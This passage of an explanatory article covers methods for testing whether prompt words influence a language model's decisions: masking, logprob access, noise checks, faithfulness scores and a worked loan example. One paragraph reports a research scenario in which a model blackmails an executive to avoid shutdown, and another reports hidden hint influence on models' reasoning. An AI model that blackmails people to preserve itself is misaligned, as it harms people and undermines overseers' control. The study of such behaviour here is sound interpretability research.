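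They then removed the hint from the prompt but kept the first sentence of that reasoning, had the model continue 100 times and counted the answers. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The hinted answer usually became more common gradually, with no single sentence responsible. So the hint could still affect the answer after it was removed, because the reasoning it had influenced was still there. The same would happen if a tester masked the hint but held the reasoning fixed.

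Macar and colleagues selected reasoning that ended in the hinted answer, so that answer's frequency had to be high once most of the reasoning was in place. The gradual rise is more informative. They also found that hinted models wrote "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, 30 percent less often. They call this "nudged reasoning", meaning that the hint biases many small choices throughout the reasoning.

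A cue can also change the reasoning without changing the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), a model switched to the answer suggested by a cue on 58 of 100 questions, had already given that answer without the cue on 37, and did not give it on 5. On the 37, adding the cue left the answer unchanged, but the reasoning then contained far fewer steps that the researchers classed as consequential. On the 5, the reasoning seemed much the same with and without the cue, though five cases are too few to support a conclusion.

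Macar and colleagues also had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview applicants for an IT job. They kept each résumé the same but changed the name to suggest a Black or White woman or man. In a mediation analysis comparing Black women with White men, the sentences in Qwen3-8B's reasoning accounted for an average of 77.5 percent of the name's effect on the decision. The mediation was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés.

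This suggests that scoring only the verdict after fixed reasoning would miss most of a name's effect, but the exact figure is uncertain because it comes from a regression on which sentences appeared, not from resampling. Macar and colleagues note elsewhere that the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" precedes a no 99 percent of the time but has almost no effect of its own, because the earlier reasoning has already settled the answer. If the regression included such sentences, it could attribute part of the name's effect to them. The researchers also chose résumés on which the model was undecided, answering yes 46.3 percent of the time on average. A name is much more likely to change the decision on these résumés than on one the model nearly always accepts.

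When researchers edit the reasoning itself, as Jiang and colleagues do when they delete "and", the model may write the same idea again later. Macar and colleagues therefore measured how many times they had to remove a sentence's content before it did not return. In their scenario, a model threatens to reveal an executive's affair to avoid being shut down. Sentences about self-preservation did not return after about one to four removals, and removing them had almost no effect on the final decision. Removing sentences about planning the blackmail had more effect.

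The way the researchers changed the reasoning also mattered. Sentences they wrote or took from other contexts had little effect on how often the model chose blackmail, but sentences with a similar meaning that the model had produced in that context sometimes eliminated blackmail. The model seems to ignore or overwrite text that doesn't fit, so a small effect from a crude edit to the reasoning may understate how much the idea matters.

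### Getting the numbers from a commercial model

Anyone who runs an open model can read all its logprobs. Access to commercial models' logprobs is less consistent and depends on the settings. Rezaee and colleagues treat GPT-4o mini's token probabilities as unavailable, but Kang and colleagues used its logprobs in their trolley experiment. In the OpenAI forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user confirms that GPT-4.1-nano accepts a request for the 20 most likely tokens at each position.

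OpenAI's reasoning models are more restrictive. A post in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* states that none of them has provided logprobs since o1-preview, and another in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". However, the user who started *GPT-5.1/5.2* got logprobs from both models by setting the reasoning effort to "none", but received an empty list when also requiring a fixed output format. OpenAI's *gpt 5.6*, a guide to a later model family, lists "none" among the available settings, but this doesn't guarantee that those models return logprobs in that mode. The posts are users' reports about particular versions, so a tester should send a trial request before planning an experiment. Google has also documented logprobs for Gemini, as in the sentiment example near the start.

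Turning reasoning off to get logprobs means testing the model's immediate answer instead of the one it gives after thinking. A word may influence one but not the other. Some interfaces also return logprobs only for the generated text and the 20 most likely tokens. If masking changes the answer and the original answer isn't among those 20, the tester can't calculate its shift.

A tester can instead run each prompt many times and count the decisions. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts hints into a model's reasoning and counts how often the response still includes an expected element. It uses 50 questions and three models, with 100 responses per question for each model and condition, for a total of 45,000. The counts include the effects of any new reasoning, and the tester can treat "approve" and "accept" as the same decision.

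The disadvantage is lower precision. In 100 runs of each prompt, the model should approve about 80 times with "steady" and 60 times without it. The standard error of that difference is about 6 percentage points, so the effect would be fairly clear. Deleting "one" only lowers P(approve) from 0.80 to 0.77, and the tester would need about 1,500 runs of each prompt for that difference to equal two standard errors. Saturated answers are even harder to measure. If P(approve) is 0.999, 100 runs have a 90 percent chance of producing no denials, and the tester then can't estimate the log-odds at all.

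Counts also depend on the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. For a choice between two single-token answers, a temperature of T divides the log-odds by T. At 0.4, the temperature used in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, an answer with a probability of 0.80 appears about 97% of the time, and one with a probability of 0.60 about 73%. A tester who wants to know what applicants will experience should use the bank's temperature. Estimating the model's underlying probabilities requires a temperature of 1.

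## Which checks separate real influence from artefact

A shift of 0.29 nats could reflect the masked word's influence, but it could also come from damage to the sentence or from rounding errors. Checks can rule out such other causes one at a time. The easiest is to measure how much the logprob changes when nothing relevant has changed.

### The noise floor

Running an identical prompt twice can misleadingly show no noise, because rounding depends on how many prompts the processor handles in a batch. Eltahir, Eyad and colleagues (2026), in *Factorized Context Attention*, a paper on querying long texts and videos, got identical results when they repeated the same batch for 11 questions, but changing the batch size from one to eight moved the answer options' log-odds by a median of 0.25 and by as much as 1.75. If P(approve) is 0.80, a 0.25 change in log-odds moves the logprob by about 0.05 nats,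 and a fall of 1.75 reverses the decision.

Other measurements suggest less noise. In *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?*, Lu and Ni (2026) used teacher forcing to score 768-token texts with Qwen3-8B in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. They found a noise floor of 0.17 to 0.22 nats per text whenever the order of the additions differed, or about 0.007 nats per token if errors in different tokens are independent. Jiang and colleagues' threshold of 0.1 nats per token is far higher, so rounding is unlikely to explain the words they call influential.

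However, an average over many tokens can understate the noise in a single decision. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran exam questions 50 times on four models and four types of processor, filling the rest of each batch with other questions. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The logits varied by similar amounts across this range, but the same change in log-odds has less effect on a probability near 0 or 1. A log-odds change of 0.1 moves a probability of 0.50 by 0.025, but one of 0.99 by only 0.001. Probabilities are therefore noisiest in close decisions, which a masked word can most easily reverse.

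A tester with an open model can remove most of this noise. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), batch size did not affect how Llama and Qwen models processed a prompt on one type of processor when the calculations used 32-bit numbers. vLLM can also fix the order of the additions, although this cut its speed to 55% of normal in Lu and Ni's test. At the very least, the tester should run the full and masked prompts in batches of the same size. Averaging several runs of the full prompt in different batches also helps, because the tester subtracts every masked logprob from the full-prompt logprob, so an error in it changes every word's score.

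The tester controls none of this with a commercial model, and the model itself may change. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to GPT-4.1 for two weeks and saw its logprobs fluctuate around stable averages. They also monitored 189 model services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in services running open-weight models. Someone who runs the full prompt on Monday and the masked prompts on Friday may be comparing two different models, so alternating full and masked prompts is safer.

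Chauvin and colleagues detect changes with a permutation test, which also works for masking. Suppose the tester runs the full and masked prompts five times each. The ten results can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways. If every full-prompt logprob is higher than every masked-prompt logprob, only 2 of the 252 divisions give a difference in averages as large as the observed one, for a p-value of 0.008. Random fluctuation is an unlikely explanation for such a result, but the shift could still come from the damage masking does to the sentence.

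### Words that should not matter

Masking any word may shift the logprob a little, whatever the word means. To measure this effect, the tester can mask words that have no bearing on the decision, such as "blue" in "The form arrived in a blue envelope". These control words should resemble the tested word in grammatical role and number of tokens, and deleting them should damage the sentence about as much. By these criteria, "blue" is a fair control for "steady" but not for "income".

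The number of words matters too, because people usually look at the top of the list. Suppose a prompt contains 120 irrelevant words whose shifts are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05 nats. A given word has less than a 0.5 percent chance of scoring above 0.13, but the chance that at least one of the 120 does so is about 43 percent. The general formula is:

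P(largest shift is below t) = Φ(t / standard deviation)ⁿ

Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value, and n is the number of words. With the same standard deviation of 0.05 nats, the formula gives the following:

| Irrelevant words | Expected largest shift | Threshold that the largest exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 120 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
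| 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

In the original eight-word loan sentence, "steady" at 0.29 and "income" at 0.19 exceed the threshold of 0.12, but "and" at 0.08 does not. A tester who also looks for large negative shifts needs a threshold of about 0.14 in either direction, and "missed" falls short of that at −0.13.

Real shifts are probably not normally distributed, because a few deletions break a sentence badly and produce more extreme values than a normal distribution would. Comparing ranks avoids the assumption of normality. If the tester picks one word in advance, the probability that its shift is larger than those of 19 comparable control words by chance is 1 in 20.

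### Grading masking by masking

Researchers often grade explanations with faithfulness scores. Two common ones are comprehensiveness, which measures how much the answer's probability falls without the top-ranked words, and sufficiency, which measures how much it falls when only those words remain:

comprehensiveness = p(answer | full prompt) − p(answer | prompt without the top words)

sufficiency = p(answer | full prompt) − p(answer | top words alone)

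A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, but these scores can't validate a masking test because they also measure the effect of deleting words. Deleting "steady" lowers P(approve) from 0.80 to 0.60, more than any other single deletion. A ranking by deletion shift puts "steady" first, so it automatically gets the highest possible comprehensiveness for one word, even if the whole fall came from damage to the sentence. The scores are more useful for grading a method that doesn't delete words, such as one based on attention, because they show how well it predicts the effects of deletion.

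The same circularity can affect more elaborate methods. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) calculates a word's importance partly from how much masking it changes the output. The paper then grades the method with Soft-NC and Soft-NS, versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency that also mask words. Such tests favour methods that use masking themselves.

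Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found another problem with these two scores. Soft-NS keeps each word with a probability equal to its importance score and sets the vectors of the other words to zero. Soft-NC does the reverse, so it tends to remove the important words. Both then measure how far the model's output distribution moves. A method that gives every word a high score therefore keeps more of the text under Soft-NS. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random importance scores kept an average of 80 words and had a Soft-NS of 0.132, where higher is better. Saliency, which uses gradients to estimate how sensitive the output is to each word, kept 21 words and had a Soft-NS of 0.087. The random scores did better largely because they kept more text.

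Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to a power chosen to give a fixed average. For example, squaring scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 lowers their average from 0.50 to 0.36. They compare methods at 19 averages, from 0.05 to 0.95, and combine the results. With the amount of text fixed, random scores came last on sufficiency for both Llama and Mistral, as they should, but no method was clearly best. On comprehensiveness, Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average result for both models.

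Grad-ELLM's lead is fragile. For Llama, it depends on BoolQ, where values run as high as 2.4, while those on the other four datasets stay below 0.82. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM averages 0.55, behind Value Zeroing, a masking method, at 0.57. With Mistral, random scores had the best comprehensiveness on one set of short film reviews. Controlling the amount of text removes one unfair advantage, but the test still sets word vectors to zero, as Huang and Chan acknowledge, so a method can still score well by finding the words whose removal does the most damage.

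### Rewriting instead of deleting

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tried to avoid damaged text. They trained a second language model, the editor, to fill gaps in a sentence so that it fits a given label. An attribution method picks the most important 10 percent of tokens, and the editor rewrites them to change the classifier's decision. If that fails, the editor gets another 10 percent, up to a maximum of half the tokens. They judge a method more faithful the fewer tokens the editor needs.

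One test of whether rewriting keeps the text normal is the percentage of edited sentences that are less probable under the classifier than 99 percent of the originals. The table shows this percentage for film-review sentences, averaged over edits to between 10 and 50 percent of the tokens. The classifier was Gemma-2b, either fine-tuned for this task or trained to follow general instructions.

| Edit | Fine-tuned model | Instruction-following model |
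|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 2.3 | 32.8 |
| Mask token | 0.5 | 93.3 |
| Attention masking | 0.1 | 62.6 |
| Rewriting (three editors) | 0.9–2.0 | 1.3–10.9 |

Rewriting clearly produces more normal text for the instruction-following model, which is closer to what most people use. The low figures for the fine-tuned model are less reassuring, because fine-tuning can make a model worse at recognising odd text.

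Erasure, one of the methods they tested, is close to a single-word masking test. It zeroes one token at a time and records the change in the gap between the two most likely labels. For the fine-tuned model, the editors had to rewrite 33 to 37 percent of the tokens in film-review sentences when erasure chose them, compared with 44 to 46 percent when they were chosen at random. For the instruction-following model, the figures were about 41 and 45 percent. When that model had to choose among four topics for news articles, erasure did no better than random selection.

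So single-word scores contained some information about the model's decisions, but not much for a general-purpose model. The gaps may be somewhat understated, because a sentence whose label never changed counted as 50 percent. The test also measures something slightly different from reliance on the original words, because the editor can replace "the" with "terrible". If the decision then changes, a new word in that position can affect it, but this doesn't show that the model relied on "the".

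### Tests with a known answer

A tester can also plant the answer and see whether the method finds it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, hid the sentence 'The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is "Yin"' in a long, unrelated passage. They asked Llama-2-7B for the password and, after it answered correctly, calculated every token's importance. Their hit ratio is the share of total importance assigned to the instructions, the hidden sentence and the question.

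Even in the shortest prompts, the methods assigned more than half of the importance to unrelated text. Beyond 2,000 tokens, several barely did better than giving every token the same score, and at 10,000 tokens the share assigned to unrelated text could exceed 90 percent. The weighted-attention method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues was among those that failed, and it gave a lot of weight to common function words and punctuation.

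Zhang and colleagues didn't test plain single-word deletion, and the hit ratio would be a harsh measure of it. Suppose deleting "Yin" shifts the logprob by 5 nats, while deleting each of 4,000 irrelevant tokens shifts it by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats. Ignoring signs, the irrelevant shifts average 0.04 nats and add up to 160, so "Yin" gets only 3 percent of the total. Yet the largest irrelevant shift should be only about 0.18 nats, so "Yin" would clearly rank first. For single-word masking, the planted word's rank and its lead over the control words are more informative than the hit ratio.

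The password test is also unusually simple, because the model only needs to copy one word. Pramanik and colleagues built a harder version by joining part of a story to a science passage and asking a question about the science. Two other language models marked the words that contained the evidence, and a method scores higher for placing importance on those words rather than on the story. This shows whether the method agrees with those models about what counts as evidence, but not whether the tested model used it. The published scores are also hard to interpret. The importance values for each text add up to 1, so HETA's score can't exceed 1, but its reported average for Llama is 5.10.

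Training a model to use a particular word gives a more certain answer. A researcher could fine-tune a loan model on invented applications in which "approve" is correct exactly when the word "teal" appears, then confirm on new applications that adding or removing "teal" reverses the decision. A masking test should then rank "teal" first. Adding a second code word that is also enough for approval would test whether the method can detect overdetermination, which a single-word test should miss. But a method that works on an artificial rule may not work on the subtler patterns that a model learns from ordinary text.

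An older approach, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), also involves training. Hooker and colleagues proposed it for image models in 2019. ROAR removes the features that a method ranks highest from all the training and test examples, trains a new model on what remains and measures how far accuracy falls. The new model is trained on incomplete inputs, so they are no longer unfamiliar to it. But it may also learn to use different evidence. If the original model relied on "steady", and "reliable" appears in the same applications, the new model can use "reliable" instead and lose no accuracy. ROAR would then make "steady" look unimportant to the original model. Retraining also takes far too much compute for someone who wants to explain one decision by a large language model.

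### What the impossibility theorems cover

Some explanation methods have limits that better testing can't remove. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that methods that are both complete and linear can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the actual input and its output for a baseline, such as a fully masked prompt. It is linear if the scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of their separate scores. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

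The theorems apply to any moderately rich class of models, which includes neural networks. They show that the scores alone can't guarantee success at tasks such as describing how a model responds to small changes in an input, finding spurious features and advising someone how to get a different decision. This doesn't mean that the methods always fail. In the earlier Shapley example, three pairs of words had identical scores, although the effect of removing one word differed greatly from pair to pair.

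Single-word masking isn't complete, because when words interact, the shifts from masking each one separately don't add up to the shift from masking them together. These theorems therefore don't cover it, but that doesn't prove it's reliable. A single-word shift correctly measures the effect of one edit, and the theorems don't establish how far that result generalises.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely. They find that once it is defined, running the model repeatedly on relevant inputs can outperform many complex attribution methods. If an applicant wants to know what would change the decision, this means testing changes the applicant could actually make.

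### One prompt through a sequence of checks

Suppose a model reads: "Applicant is a baker with steady, dependable income and one missed payment. The form arrived in a blue envelope." It gives "approve" a probability of 0.80 and "deny" 0.20. The tester suspects that the regular income helped and obtains these invented results:

| Edit | Log-odds of "approve" | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | |
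| Delete "steady" | 0.94 | 0.45 |
| Block attention to "steady" | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| Average over likely substitutes for "steady" | 1.02 | 0.37 |
| Delete "dependable" | 1.07 | 0.32 |
| Delete "steady" and "dependable" | −0.21 | 1.60 |
| Replace both with "regular, predictable" | 1.33 | 0.06 |
| Replace both with "irregular, unpredictable" | −1.20 | 2.59 |

The three masking methods give similar shifts for "steady", so the shift is unlikely to come from a quirk of one method, such as the change in token positions after a deletion. If only deletion had produced a large shift, the tester would first have had to check whether deleting the word had damaged the text.

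Next, the tester writes 20 control versions of the last sentence, each with a different adjective for the envelope, and deletes that adjective. The largest resulting shift is 0.12, so neither numerical noise nor the mere removal of an adjective explains the shift of 0.45 well. Deleting pairs of adjectives, as in "thick, blue envelope", gives a shift of at most 0.15, which is the right comparison for the joint deletion.

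Deleting both words together rules out a different mistake. From the single-word shifts, the tester might have concluded that the regular income made only a modest difference and that the model would have approved the loan anyway. With both words gone, "deny" becomes the more likely answer, because when only one was deleted, the other partly made up for the missing one.

The substitutes help show whether the model responds to the exact words or to their meaning. "Regular, predictable" leaves the log-odds almost unchanged, so the model doesn't depend on the exact words "steady" and "dependable". The opposite meaning lowers the log-odds sharply, but any unusual edit might do that. The tester therefore makes the reverse change to a rejected application from a driver with "irregular, unpredictable income". Changing the description to "steady, dependable" raises the log-odds from −0.40 to 2.10,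 which a general tendency to reject edited prompts can't explain. Reversing the edit on the baker's application would only have compared the same two prompts again.

So far the tester has measured only the model's immediate answer, but the bank lets the model reason first. The tester now runs the baker's original application 200 times with the two words and 200 times without them, with fresh reasoning each time. Counting "accept" as "approve", the model approves the loan 164 times with the words and 88 times without them, a difference of 38 percentage points with a standard error of about 4.4. The words therefore affect the decision as well as its wording, and they do so even when the model reasons first.

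None of the checks so far rules out the possibility that the model simply counts favourable adjectives, which include "regular" and "predictable". To test this, the tester collects 40 new applications that report regular pay without praising it, for example "paid 2,100 on the first of each month since 2019", and that praise something irrelevant, such as the applicant's excellent handwriting. Deleting the pay history should reduce approvals if regular income matters, while deleting the praise should reduce them if the model counts favourable adjectives.

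The tester should write down these predictions, and what would count as failure, before running the model. Lu and Ni did this and reported both the failed and the successful predictions. Suppose that deleting the pay history reduces approvals for 33 of the 40 applications, while deleting the praise reduces them for 19, about as many as chance would produce. The compliment theory is then hard to defend. If six of the seven exceptions are applicants with large savings, the tester should narrow the claim to applicants without them and test the narrower claim on another set of applications.
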